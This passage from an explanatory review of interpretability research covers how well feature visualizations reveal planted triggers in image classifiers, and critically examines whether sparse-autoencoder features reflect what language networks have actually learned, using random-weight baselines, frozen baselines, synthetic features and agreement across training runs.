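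The results of ordinary feature visualization depended on how the program represented the image. Both versions showed the output unit for the affected class in the same classifier. When the program stored the image as waves, as in the standard Fourier method, people did about as badly as with any method. When it used a small network to compute each pixel's color from its position, the pictures were among the most helpful. A researcher who tried only the Fourier method might have concluded that the unit contained no sign of the trigger.

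Pictures of units inside the network helped less than pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues had chosen the ten units in the layer before the output whose activations, when doubled, raised the affected class's score most. They suggest that a network usually recognizes a trigger through many units together, and that pictures of single units add irrelevant details.

The other successful methods came from research on adversarial examples. Two used an image generator to design patches that would make the network mislabel an image. Another, SNAFUE, looked for natural images that the network represented similarly to such patches, then kept those that fooled it best when pasted into a photograph. People may recognize a fork in a synthetic picture while the network responds to something else in it, so pasting in a picture of a real fork directly tests whether a fork fools the network.

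People did best overall when they saw the pictures from all nine methods, although the advantage was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools because each has different assumptions built in. Agreement between methods with different image priors is also better evidence against an artifact than one clear picture.

### Do planted causes resemble real ones?

Nobody designed the cues in these experiments to deceive the tools, so the experiments are fair tests of honest use. But planted cues are often unusually strong. In tests on new images, the patch and style triggers changed the label 82% to 100% of the time. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that finding these triggers may be much easier than finding real faults. The ordinary objects, which they consider more realistic, changed the label only 31% to 43% of the time.

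Networks trained in the ordinary way often rely on spurious cues that overlap with legitimate ones. A network may recognize wolves partly by the snow and partly by the fur and the shape of the head. Removing the snow might change the output only slightly, and a correct map would give the snow only a moderate score. A tool that can detect when a smiley face alone produces the label "bullfrog" could easily miss a cue like this.

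Participants also had help that a real investigator would lack. Casper and colleagues showed them pictures for the affected class, so they didn't have to find it among the network's 1,000 classes, and the right answer was always among eight options. In ordinary use, a person would have to notice that something was wrong, work out which class it affected, and identify what a strange picture showed without a list of options.

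Planted causes can also be harder to find than real ones. The tag on the horse photographs was in the data, so a researcher who looked at enough of the photographs had a chance of noticing it. A patch trigger may not appear in any of the photographs a user has. Attribution maps might therefore do better on shortcuts learned from ordinary data than on hidden triggers.

Researchers can test whether an ordinary network relies on a suspected cue without planting one. They can add the cue to many photographs, remove it from others, and measure how often the output changes. This can confirm the cues that a tool has found, but researchers can count the ones it missed only if they planted the cues themselves.

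## Do features found by a sparse autoencoder belong to the network?

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers increasingly look for features in combinations of units and use sparse autoencoders to find them.

### From units to directions

Suppose a layer of a language network has two units but represents three subjects. A text about law gives the activations (1, 0), one about music gives (0, 1), and one about cooking gives (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both law and cooking, and the second to both music and cooking, so neither has a clear label. But each subject has its own direction, meaning its own ratio of activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, real networks represent many more features than they have units in this way, which works because only a few features are active at a time.

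A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Write *x* for the list of a layer's activations. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *z*, with one number per feature, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

*z* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

Here σ sets most of the numbers to zero, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. The encoder weights *E* determine which inputs activate a feature, and the decoder weights *D* determine what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimizes the average of

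‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. In a design called TopK, the program has no penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest numbers in *z*.

The dictionary is therefore the product of an optimizer and an assumption, like a feature visualization. In the example, (0.7, 0.7) could mean cooking at full strength, or law and music at 0.7 each. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the penalty is 1 for cooking and 1.4 for the pair, so the autoencoder represents the activations as cooking. This interpretation is usually right if the subjects rarely overlap, but wrong for a text about music copyright.

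The assumption can also create features. Suppose the network represents only law and music, and many texts about music copyright give the activations (1, 1). Describing these activations with two features gives a sparsity penalty of 2, while using a single feature pointing halfway between them gives about 1.4. A dictionary with spare features will probably include a "music copyright" feature, even if the network handles law and music separately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods with this kind of non-identifiability.

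### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomized versions of the same networks. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original layer's weights. Another kept the learned word embeddings, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training.

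They also needed a control that should fail, so they kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. "Paris", for example, never had the same embedding twice.

To score a feature, one language model described it from the texts that activated it. A model was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. For the largest Pythia network, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Randomized versions of the smaller networks scored worse relative to the trained ones.

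Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The text may already consist of sparse features that a random network passes on. If *x* = *Fs*, where *s* is mostly zeros, then multiplying by random weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WF*)*s*, which changes the directions but leaves the same sparse list *s* for an autoencoder to find. A random network may also make its input sparser. In the researchers' small experiments, autoencoders needed fewer active features to reconstruct the output of a random two-layer network than to reconstruct its input.

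A feature for "Paris" in a random network is real in the sense that the network gives that token a consistent direction, but training did not produce it. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter relays the view of several researchers that the result is valid but partly due to how the descriptions were made and scored. The commenter was also not surprised that sparse autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

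The trained networks' features differed from the randomized networks' features in a way that the scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there stood for more abstract things. Features in the randomized networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers claim only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find more in trained networks than in randomized ones.

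### Looking for 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first made artificial activations from features they had chosen. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, neither of which researchers know in practice.

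In the easier setting, all 3,200 features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK found a close match for only 3 features, where a close match is a dictionary direction whose cosine with the true one is above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

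In the more realistic setting, some features appeared in one in 16 examples and others in fewer than one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The wide spread of feature frequencies explains part of this failure. The most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so an autoencoder can reconstruct a good deal without the rare ones. That explanation doesn't apply to the easier setting, where every feature mattered equally and TopK's success shows that the features could be found. The three other designs still reached a fairly good reconstruction with the wrong dictionary, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are right.

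The artificial features appeared independently of one another, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a public benchmark with correlated features, and TopK did best again. With 20 active features, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines in which they restricted part of the training:

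- *Frozen decoder*: each feature keeps a random direction, and the encoder learns when to use it.
- *Frozen encoder*: random weights decide which inputs favor each feature, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.

The activations came from two layers of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 features.

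Besides explained variance, the researchers used three common measures. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from the examples that activated them most strongly, then used each description to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. For sparse probing, a program picked the single feature that best separated texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, then tested how accurately that feature identified the concept. For causal editing, the researchers changed the features active at "Paris", trying to make the network place the city in Japan while still saying correctly that people there speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

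Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines matched the fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The table gives their results for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
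| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing and editing figures in the paper's summary come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did nearly as well as the fully trained autoencoder on probing but much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. No baseline matched the trained autoencoder on everything.

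The editing score also has a high floor. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to move Paris to Japan but preserves every other fact. One frozen dictionary for Llama explained none of the variance and scored 0.50 on probing, which is chance. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is therefore only slightly above the floor, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is well above it.

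Across both networks, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The other comparisons found no significant difference, but with only three runs of each version, that doesn't show the versions were equally good. Saying that the baselines "match" full training is therefore too strong, but the gaps are small enough that a respectable score means little unless it is compared with a baseline.

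### What the baselines could still learn

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. If a direction of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, it is the sum of a part of length 0.8 along the starting direction and a part of length 0.6 perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can point the 0.6 part in any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a learned part of length 0.6 can hold a lot of information.

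Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within reach of any soft-frozen direction is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. That rules out an exact match, but a soft-frozen direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. They also tried stricter limits. At a cosine of 0.95, the perpendicular part shrank to 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. This weakens the objection, though 0.31 is still about 15 times what chance would give.

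More importantly, both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the interpretability and probing tests depend on those activations. A feature could therefore respond to the right texts even if its decoder direction were random. This makes the frozen encoder the fairer baseline for these two tests. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, compared with an average score of 0.90 after full training, so readable descriptions do depend heavily on training.

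The result may also reflect the measures more than the features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one dictionary for the same layer of Gemma five times with different random seeds. He estimates that a difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 for probing with one feature, or 0.016 for interpretability. By that standard, the probing test could easily miss a gap of 0.03, while the interpretability gap of the same size is probably real. A newer probing test with 113 datasets instead of 5 can detect a difference of 0.004, so it would be better for comparing the frozen baselines.

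Some measures are misleading, not just noisy. Chanin found two whose scores could fall as an autoencoder trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, one of them ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones, while probing scores rose with the quality of the dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that increasing the training text from 5 million to 50 million tokens made little difference to interpretability and probing scores.

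A trained dictionary can clearly outperform a random one when the task is demanding enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match corresponding items, such as terms in different languages. The trained dictionary beat a random-encoder dictionary of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. In the main experiments, the random dictionary also did worse than the network's plain activations, so turning activations into a long sparse list was not enough to improve matching.

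Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". But this critique doesn't support their conclusion that TopK's success with known features was an artifact of the artificial data. They base that conclusion on the fact that frozen versions of TopK also scored well on Gemma. If the measures can't be used to determine whether a dictionary has found the real features, those scores aren't evidence that TopK failed to find them.

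### Do two dictionaries agree?

If features belong to the network, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights should find the same ones. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two such autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found more agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

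This is hard to reconcile with one explanation Korznikov and colleagues propose for the soft-frozen result, that ordinary training changes the directions only slightly. They suspect this because in one run most directions had barely moved by the time the reconstruction was nearly as good as it would get. But if two dictionaries start from unrelated random directions and each direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start, a direction from one will have a cosine of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with a direction from the other, even if their learned parts point exactly the same way. Features that reach a cosine of 0.7 in nearly every run must have moved much farther from their starting points, at least in GPT-2.

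Stable features also had more effect on the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of either stable or unstable features from the reconstruction, then fed it back into GPT-2. The unstable sets were four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing stable features made next-token predictions much worse, while removing unstable ones had only a modest effect. Descriptions of unstable features more often concerned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often concerned phrases or groups of related meanings.

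Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The plane is a property of the data, but the directions an autoencoder finds in it depend on its starting weights. More training didn't solve the problem in GPT-2, where about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

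Agreement between runs, unlike readability, also helps distinguish a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic descriptions could still get high scores. But agreement can't reveal an error that every run makes. The "music copyright" feature would reappear in every run because the penalty and the texts stay the same. The amount of agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. With the original design, which uses a penalty like the one in the formula, 81% of features were stable at about the same sparsity, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

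### Changing the network through a feature

Researchers can use steering to test whether the network responds to a feature's direction. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations and look for a change in the generated text. *Steering LLMs?* notes that features have shown some ability to control text this way. Researchers disagree about how well this works compared with simpler methods. Chanin cites work by Wu and colleagues in which steering with features did worse than writing a suitable prompt, while *Steering LLMs?* argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

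A successful intervention shows that the direction affects the output, which a readable description or agreement between runs can't do. But it doesn't prove that the network uses the direction as a single feature. Even if the network represented law and music separately, adding the "music copyright" direction would probably produce text about music copyright, because that direction is the sum of the two. If the researcher adds ten times as much of a direction as any natural text produces, the result has the same weakness as a feature visualization made from an extreme input.

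### A convincing case for one feature

One readable feature in the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues concerned expressions about future events and deadlines. Suppose an ordinary dictionary contains a feature with the same description. To show that it belongs to the network, a researcher could begin by testing the description on new texts from the whole range of the feature's activations, including texts that mention deadlines without a typical word such as "tomorrow" and texts with "tomorrow" in a song title. If the feature responds to the song titles but not to the deadlines, it may be only a token detector of the kind that also appears in random networks.

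The researcher would then look for an equally good deadline feature in a network with random weights and in a dictionary with a frozen encoder. The researcher has to compare the original feature with the best one in each, because a search through 73,728 features will find some good matches by chance. The researcher should also choose the features on one set of texts and score them on another, so that chance matches don't inflate the scores.

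The feature should also reappear in dictionaries trained with different starting weights, sizes and sparsity rules. Two features with similar directions could still affect the network differently, so a match in direction isn't enough. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing a feature carries over to its match in another dictionary, using random-decoder dictionaries as controls.

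Finally, before removing the feature, the researcher should predict the effect. Removing a deadline feature, for example, should make the network less likely to continue "The report is due" with a date, but should hardly change its predictions about past events. Removing random features with similar frequency and strength should not have the same effect. If the feature passes this test, the researcher could split its direction into likely parts, such as "future" and "obligation", and change each one separately. If each part has its own effect on the network's predictions, the deadline feature may be just a combination that the sparsity penalty favored.
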